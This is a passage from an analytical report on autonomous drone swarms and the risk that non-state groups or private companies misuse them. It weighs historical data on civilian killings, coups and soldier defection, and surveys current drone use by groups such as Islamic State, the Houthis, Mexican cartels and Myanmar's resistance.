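Governments have begun to produce lethal drones in large numbers. Under its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, the Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous machines, possibly tens of thousands, within two years. In late 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines in Ukraine. These drones are built to fight armies, so his doubt that governments would build drones for mass killing still stands, but their intended purpose would hardly matter to a terrorist who stole them.

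People fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, according to Scharre. A group that captured a thousand would need many pilots to use them all at once. Russell worried that software changes could turn such drones into autonomous weapons. A stockpile that poses a modest risk today could then become much more dangerous without anyone building another drone.

The record on keeping military weapons away from non-state groups is poor. Russell reports that, according to the UN, such groups in Libya received Turkish Kargu drones and used them in 2020 despite an arms embargo. This contradicts a strong version of Scharre's view, in which governments reliably control the weapons they make. But it doesn't show that a group could obtain ten thousand drones, since a state can send a few to an ally and still refuse to supply enough to threaten itself.

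Home-made drones struck a Russian base in Syria in a coordinated attack at around the time of the *IEEE Spectrum* exchange. Russell counts 13 drones and Turchin 31. Turchin estimates that they cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars in damage. The attack shows that an armed group could send more than one or two drones at a defended target, though both numbers are within the range where Russell thinks human pilots would suffice. Companies fly more than 3,000 small drones at once in aerial displays, but those drones are centrally controlled and nobody tries to stop them.

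### What it costs to stop a swarm

In 2017 Russell knew of no effective countermeasures against swarms. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected that a very large swarm would defeat it. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who develops cheap autonomous drones, urged the US government to fund many small projects on defences. He called developing them a "hard research problem" and wanted the work done before anyone needed the results.

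In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse judged that in 2025 it was still much cheaper to build and operate a drone swarm than to protect against one. They support this with a general paper on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, not with prices for particular defences. Those prices vary enormously, from an anti-aircraft missile that can cost thousands of times as much as a hobby drone to chicken wire, which costs almost nothing.

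A government may be able to afford a defense against drones even if it costs more than the attack. Suppose a group launches 1,000 drones at Turchin's price of $200 each, for a total of $200,000. (The other numbers here are invented.) If each interception costs $1,000, stopping them all costs $1 million. That is five times what the attackers spent, but most governments could easily afford it. If the government uses one $1 million missile per drone, it spends $1 billion.

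Defenders also have to pay for equipment at every place that might be attacked. If 5,000 schools, stations and stadiums each need equipment worth $1 million, the government has to spend $5 billion before the first attack, even if each interception is free. The attackers need to choose only one target. When Crowder suggested using drones to fight drones, Russell replied that the defenders would need them in position almost everywhere that someone might attack.

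A defence that works against a small attack can also fail against a large one. If a group launches 20 drones, of which half work, and the defenders stop 90% of the working drones, one gets through. With 10,000 drones and the same percentages, 500 get through. The defenders would probably stop a smaller share of the larger attack, because jammers and guns can deal with only a limited number of targets at once.

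A government can still win even if defending against drones costs more than attacking with them. It may have thousands of times as much money as a terrorist group, so it can afford the difference for a long time. It can also use cheap drones against the group, which has to protect its own camps and leaders. If swarms are hard to stop, the side with more of them has the advantage, unless the other side is good at hiding. Terrorists who live among civilians therefore benefit more from cheap drones than a militia that holds a town.

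### Owning drones and commanding a swarm

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains why some armed forces and armed groups adopt a new way of fighting while others don't. The more an innovation costs, and the more an organisation has to change to use it, the fewer adopt it and the more slowly it spreads. A civilian market helps with cost because businesses then pay for much of the development. Organisations find it easier to change if they are young, experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly.

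Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisation, so few navies use them well. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to recruit and prepare people who will die in the attack. Horowitz found that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it even though they could afford it.

The table applies this reasoning to drones. The entries are rough judgements.

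| Capability | Money needed | Organisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| A few piloted drones | Low | A few trained people |
| Thousands of drones that each find their own targets | Moderate to high | Large-scale buying, testing, storage and transport |
| A swarm whose members cooperate while under attack | High, unless someone sells a finished system | Engineers, realistic exercises and a plan for using the swarm |
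| An automated army that can hold territory | Very high | Factories, repair, supply and some form of administration |

A terrorist cell can meet the requirements in the first row with consumer products, but both requirements grow in later rows. An author at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, sees few limits on swarm size but notes that a swarm needs software and hardware for sharing information, and enough money to sustain development and purchases. A group in hiding would struggle to test thousands of drones together without attracting attention.

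Scharre's comments to 80,000 Hours support the distinction between the second and third rows. He said that 10,000 drones looking for targets independently are very different from 10,000 working together, because a coordinated group can attack from several directions at once and respond to what the enemy does. He also thinks figuring out how to use a new weapon usually matters more to an army than getting it first. He expected swarm warfare to develop over several decades, and armies were still working out how to use swarms.

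In *Killer robots*, Sinclair argues that the new weapons favour rich, organised societies. Terrorists might buy, steal or make some, but states would have more of them and use them better. He also doubts that terrorists would bother, since crude bombs already work well enough for an atrocity. If a group uses drones to kill fifty people it would otherwise have killed with a truck, the drones add nothing to the expected loss. Sinclair's argument is weaker for targets that trucks and bombs can't easily reach, such as a politician behind several security barriers.

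AI could reduce the amount of organisation a group needs, which is a more serious problem for this use of Horowitz's theory. According to Scharre, armies have squads, platoons and battalions largely because no human commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software that coordinates 10,000 drones would do much of the work of those middle layers. If an arms company sold this software as a finished product, the buyer would get the results of years of exercises without having conducted any.

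This suggests that the danger from non-state groups could grow slowly for years and then quickly, once somebody sells or leaks a swarm that is easy to use. A group that obtained one would still have to store it, transport it and choose when to attack, but some militias already manage these tasks with rockets.

### When a private army becomes a government

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much more extreme possibility, in which a non-state actor builds an automated military from scratch. They think a company with the most advanced technology could do this very quickly during an *industrial explosion*, when AI and robots build factories that produce more robots, so output grows far faster than today.

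They also calculate that ten billion insect-sized drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit in a large aircraft hangar. At 16 cubic centimetres each, the drones would take up 160,000 cubic metres, and such a hangar holds about 250,000. They infer that someone could potentially build such a force quickly and in secret.

Making the drones would be harder than storing them, though. A factory that made a million drones a day would need about 27 years to make ten billion. It would also need workers or robots, power and materials, all of which are harder to hide than a full hangar. An industrial explosion (very rapid growth in industrial output) could greatly shorten that time. Without one, the hangar calculation is little evidence of what a private group could do.

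Horowitz's theory suggests that the non-state actor most able to build an automated army would resemble a leading AI company more than a terrorist cell. Such a company would have the money, the engineers and a habit of experimenting. A militia hiding from an army has none of these on the necessary scale. The powerful heads of such companies also appear in scenarios about coups.

The group would still have to survive until its army was ready. A government that noticed could send inspectors, cut off the power or use its existing forces. How long the government has to act depends on how fast the private force grows. If the force doubled every month (another invented number), it would be 64 times as large after officials had argued for six months about whether to intervene. If it doubled every two years, the same delay would hardly matter.

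A private army of this kind is a case of proliferation at first, but it becomes a case of power concentration if the company defeats the state and governs in its place. To avoid counting the harm twice, it seems more sensible to classify the case by its outcome, because most of the harm would come from years of rule without checks. For prevention, how the company takes power matters more, because a law that stops a president from misusing the national army would do nothing about a private one.

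A militia wouldn't need an industrial explosion to take over a country with a small, badly equipped army. With a few thousand working drones, it might win a civil war and become the government, as rebels with rifles have done many times. Those rebels needed thousands of fighters, who then expected jobs, land or a share of power. A leader who won mainly with machines would owe such rewards to far fewer people.

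## What history shows about violence by states and by non-state groups

Armed conflicts killed about 4.2 million people between 1989 and 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, updated October 2026). People using ordinary weapons caused nearly all of these deaths, so they show how much harm states and non-state groups did with the weapons they had, but not what an automated army would do. Other records show how often soldiers stopped a ruler by refusing orders.

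### Who kills civilians

The 4.2 million includes combatants who died in battle. About 1.3 million of the deaths came from *one-sided violence*, in which a government or an organised group deliberately attacks civilians. Both numbers come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that compiles them from news reports and other records.

Governments account for most civilian deaths over the long run. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, uses UCDP data up to 2022 and attributes 976,843 of these deaths to states and 528,995 to rebels. The ratio is probably more useful than the totals. Together they come to about 1.5 million, more than Our World in Data reports for a longer period, and Chae dates them from 1946, although the UCDP series on one-sided violence starts in 1989.

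Even the ratio of civilians killed by states to those killed by rebels depends on a single event. In 1994 the Rwandan army, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi in a hundred days, according to a report by Alison Des Forges that Tufts University cites. UCDP attributes the genocide mainly to the government. Without those 500,000 deaths, rebels would have killed more civilians than states, about 529,000 compared with 477,000.

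The split also changes quickly from year to year. *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria* (Pettersson, Davies and colleagues) reports that killings by governments more than tripled in 2020, largely because Ethiopian and Eritrean troops massacred civilians in Tigray. In 2025 non-state groups did most of the killing. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the deaths caused by governments that year at almost 5,900.

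| Period | Civilians killed in one-sided violence | Killed by governments | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 1.5 million | 977,000 | 65% |
| 2019 | just over 5,000 | just under 900 | about 18% |
| 2020 | almost 7,700 | over 3,000 | about 40% |
| 2025 | 76,500 | almost 5,900 | about 8% |

The 2025 total for one-sided violence was the highest since 1994, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), and more than five times the 14,200 deaths that Rustad gives for 2024. The main reason was the killing in El Fasher, a city in Darfur that a Sudanese paramilitary alliance captured after a long siege. Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of 60,000 dead there. If the one-sided total includes all of them, governments were responsible for about 36% of the remaining deaths.

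The main force in that alliance, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), is only technically a non-state group. Sudan's government created it in 2013, largely from militias that had fought for the government in Darfur, and its commander helped the army chief carry out a coup in 2021. The two men went to war with each other in 2023. A state therefore built, armed and lost control of the force that committed the worst non-state massacre in the UCDP data.

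SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in 2009 that killings by governments had declined since the 1990s, partly because governments had come to rely on allied militias for abuses their own armies used to commit. Counting those deaths as non-state violence understates the danger from governments.

UCDP's definitions also leave out some of what states do. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) excludes killings in prisons and other government facilities, which are a standard method of repression. It also excludes civilians who die in crossfire or when an army bombs a military target. The proportions are very different for bombs and shells. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli attacks account for 56% of civilian deaths in 2025* (2026), states carried out 85% of the incidents that the Explosive Weapons Monitor recorded in 2025, and these weapons killed about 22,600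 civilians that year.

Another research group, ACLED, attributes 59% of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state groups and mobs. It recorded only about 4,200 civilians killed by the RSF in the first eleven months of the year and called this a likely undercount. Experienced researchers' counts for the deadliest group of the year differ more than tenfold, so small differences between the death totals for states and non-state groups don't mean much.

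### Rummel's count of killing by governments

UCDP's data begin after the worst state killing of the twentieth century. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to cover the earlier period. He coined the word *democide* for a government's intentional killing of unarmed people, including deaths from lethal prison conditions and some famines. He estimated that democide killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, roughly four times as many as died in battle. He later raised the estimate to 262 million for the whole century, after adding colonial deaths and the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward.

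Rummel collected published estimates for each regime, set a low and a high figure, and chose a number in between. This method works if the errors in the published estimates roughly cancel out, but exiles, rival governments and wartime propagandists often had reasons to exaggerate. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia in 2004 and concluded that Rummel had relied on inflated sources. Rummel replied that Yugoslavia was a tiny part of his data.

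The Soviet figure matters much more, because Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. Soviet archives that opened around 1991 record about 800,000 executions under Stalin and more than 1.5 million deaths in camps and labour colonies. Famine and deportation killed millions more, and historians disagree about how many of those deaths to count as killings. But few historians who work with the archives now estimate a total near 62 million.

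Even if Rummel's original total of 169 million is three times too high, governments killed about 56 million people in 88 years, or 640,000 a year. That supports the premise that a government without checks can do far more harm than any terrorist group has done. It doesn't follow that a typical seizure of power is this deadly, because the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70% of Rummel's total, and most dictatorships kill far fewer people.

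### Terrorism and the problem with averages

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, the fewest since its data begin in 2007, and 10,882 in 2015, the worst year. UCDP's figures may include many of the same deaths, so adding the two could count them twice. Only 1% of the 2025 deaths occurred in countries unaffected by conflict.

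The average terrorist attack in 2025 killed 1.8 people. This average is a poor measure of the danger of a catastrophe, because the sizes of attacks have a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which extreme events are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, 67 times the average. The deadliest attack of 2024 killed 237, and the deadliest of 2023 killed over 1,100.

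Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this pattern in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013) to ask how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. They took a database of more than 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted curves to the largest ones. One of those curves is a *power law*:

chance that a large attack kills at least *x* people = (x / 10)^−(α − 1)

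Here a "large" attack is one that kills at least ten people, and *α* describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. The estimate of *α* was about 2.4. At that value, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about one twenty-fifth as common as those that kill at least ten. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people in the data, and about one large attack in 2,600 would be at least that deadly.

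The database contains roughly 1,000 large attacks. If each had a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least as many people as the September 11 attack in New York, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^1,000, or about 32%. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with other curves and many random resamplings of the data, and got 11% to 35%. An attack of that size was therefore unlikely in any given year but not extraordinary over four decades. They also estimated a chance of very roughly 20% to 50% for another one in the following decade if attacks continued at a similar rate. None occurred, which is consistent with that forecast but does little to confirm it.

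Small changes in α greatly change the chance of a very deadly attack. With 1,000 large attacks, the chance of at least one as deadly as the New York attack is 20% if α is 2.5 and 49% if it is 2.3, and a few hundred more data points would not settle which value is right. Autonomous weapons could change α itself. If swarms made it easier to turn a small attack into a large one, and α fell to 2.2, the chance would rise to 69% without any increase in the number of large attacks.

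An average death toll from a quiet period will usually be too low. Under the power law with α = 2.4, attacks at least as deadly as the New York attack cause about 11% of all deaths from large attacks in the long run, but most samples of a few hundred attacks contain none. Estimates of state violence have the same problem, because a single genocide accounts for much of the UCDP total since 1989.

### How often coups happen

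Powell and Thyne (2011) published what is now the most widely used list of coups in their paper *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least a week. The updated list contains 491 attempts since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successes by 2024, so about half succeeded. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

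These attempts are spread over more than 12,000 *country-years* (one country observed for one year). On average, about 4% of countries had a coup attempt each year, and about 2% had a successful one. The 2% is twice the 1% in the worked example at the start, but that example counted only the risk that automation adds. The historical average also mixes countries where coups are routine with countries that have never had any.

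More seriously, the definition excludes self-coups, because a president who closes parliament isn't trying to remove the sitting executive. The coup statistics therefore leave out the scenario that many people fear most from automated forces.

Soldiers lead most coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), which covers 1950 to 2020, finds that high-ranking officers led more coups than any other group and that civilians led only a few. The obvious explanation is that officers already command the people a coup requires. If so, machines that obey whoever controls their software would help civilians more than generals, and past coups are a poor guide to what a company head or a minister might attempt.

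Juntas can also stay in power without military robots. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups in Africa in about five years. Mali's military leader promised elections for February 2024, postponed them indefinitely, and in 2025 approved a law giving himself a renewable five-year term without an election. The juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger also extended their rule by five years. All three juntas face jihadist insurgencies they have not defeated, but they have so far kept control of the state.

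### When security forces defect

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, makes the best-known case that the loyalty of soldiers matters. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One of their explanations is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society. Soldiers are then more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd and less likely to think the crowd wants to kill them, so they are more willing to defect.

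In *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three successful uprisings with three failures and found that defections by the security forces did much to determine the outcome. But it is hard to tell from such comparisons how much the defections caused the success. If Singh's argument about coups also holds for uprisings, soldiers will desert a government that is already losing, so some of the governments that fell after their troops defected would presumably have fallen anyway.

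Defection has also become a less reliable protection. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s. In Syria many thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Part of the reason, as the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin described in 2010, is that a ruler can fill his most important units with members of his own ethnic group, who expect to suffer if he falls. Those soldiers stay loyal, while soldiers from excluded groups become more likely to desert.

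McLauchlin's finding suggests that automation would change less for a ruler who already has hand-picked troops than for one who relies on conscripts. Many governments can still find people willing to fire. UCDP's Therese Pettersson told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that Tanzania was among the notable cases of killing by governments in 2025, and that the violence there targeted people protesting after the October election.

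### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency while holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He stood on a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup, and a few tank crews switched to his side.

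The plotters prepared to storm the building on the second night. The plan depended on paratroopers, interior ministry troops and Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Alpha's officers decided not to take part, and the commander of the paratroopers stalled while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side. The assault never began, though three protesters died, and the defence minister withdrew his troops the next day.

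Once the coup had failed, every officer involved had a strong reason to say he had refused, so it is hard to tell who resisted and who was waiting. Singh puts more weight on the plotters' failure to convince the army that they had won. The plotters looked nervous at their press conference, and the state television news showed Yeltsin on the tank. Both accounts could be right, since an officer who doubts that a coup will succeed finds it easier to follow his conscience.

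The army's restraint did not last. In October 1993, during Yeltsin's conflict with the parliament, tanks shelled the same building on his orders. The generals had hesitated and Alpha was again reluctant to storm it, but a handful of tanks, crewed mostly by officers, was enough to break the resistance. The official count was about 150 dead in Moscow. A ruler whose army is mostly unwilling may still succeed if a few crews obey.

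### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024 and banned political activity. The constitution allowed the National Assembly to overturn the declaration by a majority vote, so he had to keep its members from meeting, and he sent special forces by helicopter.

The troops' helicopters needed permission to enter restricted airspace over the capital. A colonel who knew nothing of the operation withheld it because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, and this delayed the troops by about forty minutes. Lawmakers climbed over the fence around parliament while their staff blocked the doors with furniture. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not carry out the order. Another colonel testified that he told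 reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. At about 1 am, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Yoon denied ordering the removal of the lawmakers. The Constitutional Court found against him and removed him from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

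Hardly anyone in this case disobeyed openly. The soldiers entered the grounds and broke windows, but they moved slowly and avoided hurting people. The delay was enough because the Assembly needed only two and a half hours to vote down martial law. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers killed well over a hundred people when they put down an uprising in Gwangju, and the memory of that massacre probably made officers in 2024 more reluctant to use force.

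### Beijing, June 1989

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of protests in Tiananmen Square. Crowds surrounded the first columns of troops, talked to the soldiers and brought them food. The columns withdrew to the outskirts. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, declined to lead his troops into the city. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking that the army not enter the capital.

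The leadership had time to remove Xu, whom a military court later sentenced to five years in prison, and to assemble roughly 200,000 soldiers from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the troops advanced again with orders to reach the square by morning, and this time they fired on the crowds. The 38th Group Army, under other officers, did much of the killing on the western approach. The government counted 200 to 300 dead, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand.

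According to an internal military report, about 110 officers seriously broke discipline and 1,400 soldiers abandoned their weapons and fled. If those figures are right, under 1% of the force deserted. Xu's refusal was much more open than anything the officers in Seoul did, but it achieved less. The two-week delay in Beijing gave the leadership time to find more obedient troops, while the Assembly in Seoul used a much shorter delay to end the emergency lawfully. Refusal seems to work best when another institution can quickly use the delay it creates.

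These cases fit the assumption in the earlier twenty-unit model that each refusing unit makes a plot harder. They also show that a ruler can replace the units that refuse, which the model leaves out. Much of the useful resistance in Seoul came from people in supporting jobs, such as the colonel who controlled the airspace. An automated force might still need some people in those jobs.

### From human armies to automated ones

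No country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines, so all of this evidence comes from human armies. The closest thing to a test is how governments behave when their armies become more capable, which Chae studied using data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. A stronger military was associated with more killing of civilians in autocracies and less in democracies. Stronger militaries also killed more when the victims belonged to an ethnic group excluded from power.

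Chae's explanation is that military capability has two effects. It reduces the risk that desperate, badly supervised soldiers will attack civilians against their commanders' wishes, but it also makes an army better able to carry out massacres the government wants. Machines would presumably strengthen both effects. But Chae measured conventional military strength, which mostly meant more money and equipment for human soldiers, so the study can't isolate the effect of replacing soldiers with machines.

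The Rwandan genocide is a reason not to rely too much on the need for human participants as a safeguard against mass killing. The government used the army and the state administration, and an estimated 175,000 to 210,000 civilians also took part in the killing. Some wanted land or plunder, and others joined because the organisers threatened to kill them. A ruler who can recruit that many killers doesn't need automation. The historical record suggests that refusal sometimes stops a ruler, but not that mass atrocities require either willing soldiers or machines.

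The comparison is also somewhat unfair to states, which have killed more people partly because they own nearly all the tanks, aircraft and prisons. A terrorist cell that kills twenty people may have wanted to kill twenty thousand. In El Fasher, the RSF, a non-state force with heavy weapons and control of territory, killed on the scale of a brutal government. This supports the premise that some armed groups would use much greater power if they had it. It doesn't establish that autonomous weapons would give a small cell such power, since the RSF had tens of thousands of fighters and years of state support.

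Some groups also change category when they take control of a state. UCDP's *FPR* describes how the dataset classifies killings of civilians by the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel movement that ended the genocide. Killings before the movement took power in July 1994 count as violence by a non-state group, and later killings count as government violence.

Terrorism figures may improve because a group is succeeding. The Institute for Economics & Peace warns that jihadists in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, have reduced their attacks on civilians while they consolidate territory and try to win over local people. Deaths from terrorism in Burkina Faso fell by 45% in 2025. If the insurgents take the capital, UCDP will classify them as the government and count any massacres they commit afterwards as violence by a state.

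## Armed drones and AI in the hands of non-state groups today

Non-state groups have used armed drones for about a decade, and there is a good deal of evidence about how they acquire and use them. Almost all of it is about drones that a person steers or that fly to a location someone chose before launch. Russell's argument about scalable weapons is about large numbers of machines that find their own targets, so this evidence tests only part of it.

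More groups have drones than a few years ago. In 2020 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions reported that at least 20 non-state armed groups had obtained armed or unarmed drones. A later academic review estimated that 65 criminal, insurgent or terrorist organisations had obtained them. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Both figures appear in the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) produced with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which traces weapons found in war zones.

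### How investigators study the problem

UNOCT and CAR sent a questionnaire to all UN member states in August 2022. By the end of February 2023, officials from 21 states, about a ninth of the total, had completed it, including Burkina Faso, Mexico, Nigeria and Ukraine. Nobody checked their answers, and a government at war with a group may exaggerate how much foreign help the group receives.

CAR's fieldwork is stronger evidence. Its investigators examine captured drones and try to trace them through manufacturers and distributors to the buyer. They can do this only where someone gives them access to the equipment, so they know much more about the war in Iraq than about most others.

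*The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Morais Figueiredo, 2024), a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), analysed a data set of drone incidents in Africa from January 2018 to June 2023. A second UNIDIR study, *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), examined which groups in Myanmar use drones, where and against whom. It attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, freely available technical knowledge, informal networks that share it, and improvised workshops. Such data sets miss unreported incidents, which are probably most common in remote areas.

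### Buying, building and learning

UNOCT asked governments how groups in their territory had obtained drones or tried to.

| Route | States reporting it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Buying commercial products | 14 |
| Smuggling across borders | 11 |
| Building or modifying drones | 10 |
| Supply by a state | 8 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners | 5 |
| Capture or loss while soldiers or police were using them | 4 |

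The average government reported 2.6 routes. The routes overlap, since a smuggler may carry drones that somebody bought legally in a shop.

Islamic State obtained drones and parts through several channels at once. Conflict Armament Research examined 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered from the group and traced seven of them to distributors in the Middle East, Central Asia and South-East Asia. One company that had received two of the drones said it sold to individual customers for cash and kept no record of who they were. For more specialised parts, the group's buyers used a European company that claimed to sell payment systems to shops and restaurants. People using the names of invented employees discussed technical questions with suppliers by email, and in December 2014 the company ordered a small jet engine.

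Groups also learn from one another. A third of the governments had seen groups cooperate to obtain drones, and a statistical study cited by UNOCT found that the best predictor of a group adopting drones was contact with another group that already used them. Islamic State had a training centre and a central team of technicians. In Myanmar, the organisation Shar Htoo Waw supplies training and materials to other resistance units. In terms of adoption-capacity theory, such networks let new groups skip much of the experimenting.

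A group doesn't need a government's help to get a quadcopter, but state help seems to matter more for large attacks than for small ones. Eight governments reported state supply, though only one gave any information to support the claim. Three governments reported actual or attempted "swarm" attacks, a term UNOCT applies to any mass launch, even if the drones don't communicate with one another. All three were fighting groups with powerful state backing, but three governments are a tiny sample.

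### From Mosul to the Sahel and Mexico

Islamic State was the first group to use armed drones routinely. Researchers found 338 reports of its drone use in Iraq and Syria between September 2016 and February 2018, and 262 of these involved offensive action. During the battle for Mosul, its operators used drones to drop small explosives on Iraqi soldiers and to guide the drivers of car bombs. The drones were mainly small and remotely piloted, but the group also tried to build larger and faster ones. A clearance team found a completed jet engine more than two metres long at one of its former weapons workshops in Mosul.

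The Houthis, who have controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, went much further. In 2015 they had a small quadcopter, allegedly stolen from a television studio. In late 2016 they crashed drones into the radars of missile defence systems and then fired missiles that the damaged systems couldn't stop. By September 2018 investigators had documented a model that could fly up to 1,500 km, and the Houthis went on to attack airports in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

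UN investigators have repeatedly linked Houthi weapons to Iran, which denies arming the movement. Yemen's internationally recognised government, which is fighting the Houthis, told the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism that its officials had seized 548 propellers in April 2022 and 100 engines in January 2023. If those figures are right, the Houthis were assembling drones by the hundred instead of relying on deliveries of finished ones.

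Their early quadcopter was remotely piloted, but the 2016 attack drone was preprogrammed and could only glide to a location entered before launch. A preprogrammed drone is closer to a cheap, slow missile than to an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select its own target. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes one-way attack drones in general as becoming more like short-range missiles.

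Houthi drones have reached well-defended cities but usually killed few people there. One killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024, and another wounded about twenty people in the Israeli resort of Eilat in September 2025.

In the Sahel, jihadist groups started with unarmed drones. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, used commercial drones to film propaganda in 2018. In early 2023, UN experts reported that JNIM and two branches of Islamic State in West Africa were using them for surveillance. JNIM has since dropped explosives on soldiers and rival militias from remotely piloted commercial drones. By late 2025, non-state groups had used drones in conflict in at least nine African countries, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

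Mexican cartels also rely on remotely piloted commercial drones. Police in the state of Guanajuato seized a quadcopter carrying a home-made bomb in 2017. By 2021 the Jalisco New Generation Cartel was attacking with more than one drone at a time. In one incident, two drones injured two officers who were clearing roads the cartel had blocked. In August 2024 the Mexican army acknowledged that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers.

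Most of these attacks killed few people, but drones that reach a crowd can kill dozens, even when they are neither autonomous nor launched in the thousands. In October 2023 drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The government reported 89 deaths and blamed terrorist groups, though none claimed responsibility. In September 2025 a drone killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, according to local rescuers, who blamed the RSF, the paramilitary force then besieging the city. The RSF has military drones that carry far larger warheads than a shop-bought quadcopter can. The United Arab Emirates denies sending weapons to the RSF, but UN experts have found the allegations credible.

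### Myanmar's drone war

Myanmar has the most intensive use of drones by non-state groups that researchers have measured in detail. The army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and now faces opposition from hundreds of armed groups, some decades old and others formed after the coup. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) draws on the organisation's event data and 17 interviews with fighters, army defectors, journalists and analysts.

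The first report of a resistance drone attack came in December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded over 2,100 strike events, an average of about 50 a month, at more than 600 locations. ACLED counts all strikes on the same place on the same day as one event and leaves out strikes during battles, so the resistance launched far more drones than the total suggests.

The newer groups began by fitting explosives to drones made for photography or farming, then learned to build their own from commercial parts. In April 2024 they attacked the capital, Naypyidaw, with home-made drones. The defence intelligence publisher Janes reported that the drones were 3D-printed and called the attack the first of its kind on the city. The resistance said it had hit military targets, while the army said it had shot down seven drones.

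The army then caught up. In September 2024 it asked China to block exports of drone parts to the resistance, and China closed some of its border crossings. Farming drones that fighters had bought for about $3,000 in 2023 now cost around $6,250. The army also installed jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, at almost all its major bases. One small group lost seven drones to the jammers and went back to fighting on the ground.

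Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) counted 55 drone strike events in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the army. The remaining 15 amount to about eight a month. That is far below the earlier average of 50, but the two organisations may count differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. ACLED's account of a shift in the army's favour is probably more reliable than a comparison of the two counts.

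ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths to the army's drone strikes, including at least 158 civilians, but gives no equivalent total for the resistance. Even with such a total, it would be odd to count every resistance strike as part of the danger from non-state groups, because many hit the forces of a junta that had seized power. But civilians have also been in danger. In 2023 a jammed resistance drone crashed into a monastery and injured a novice monk, and in February 2026 a drone attack that the army blamed on the resistance struck a passenger aircraft at Myitkyina airport.

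Myanmar's army received equipment and training from China and Russia, while the resistance built its drone force largely without direct supplies from governments. But the resistance's parts came through Chinese suppliers and across the Chinese border, so it still depended on what states allowed. A government can therefore weaken a non-state group by restricting commercial trade, even if it never supplied the group.

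### A weapons cell with AI engineers

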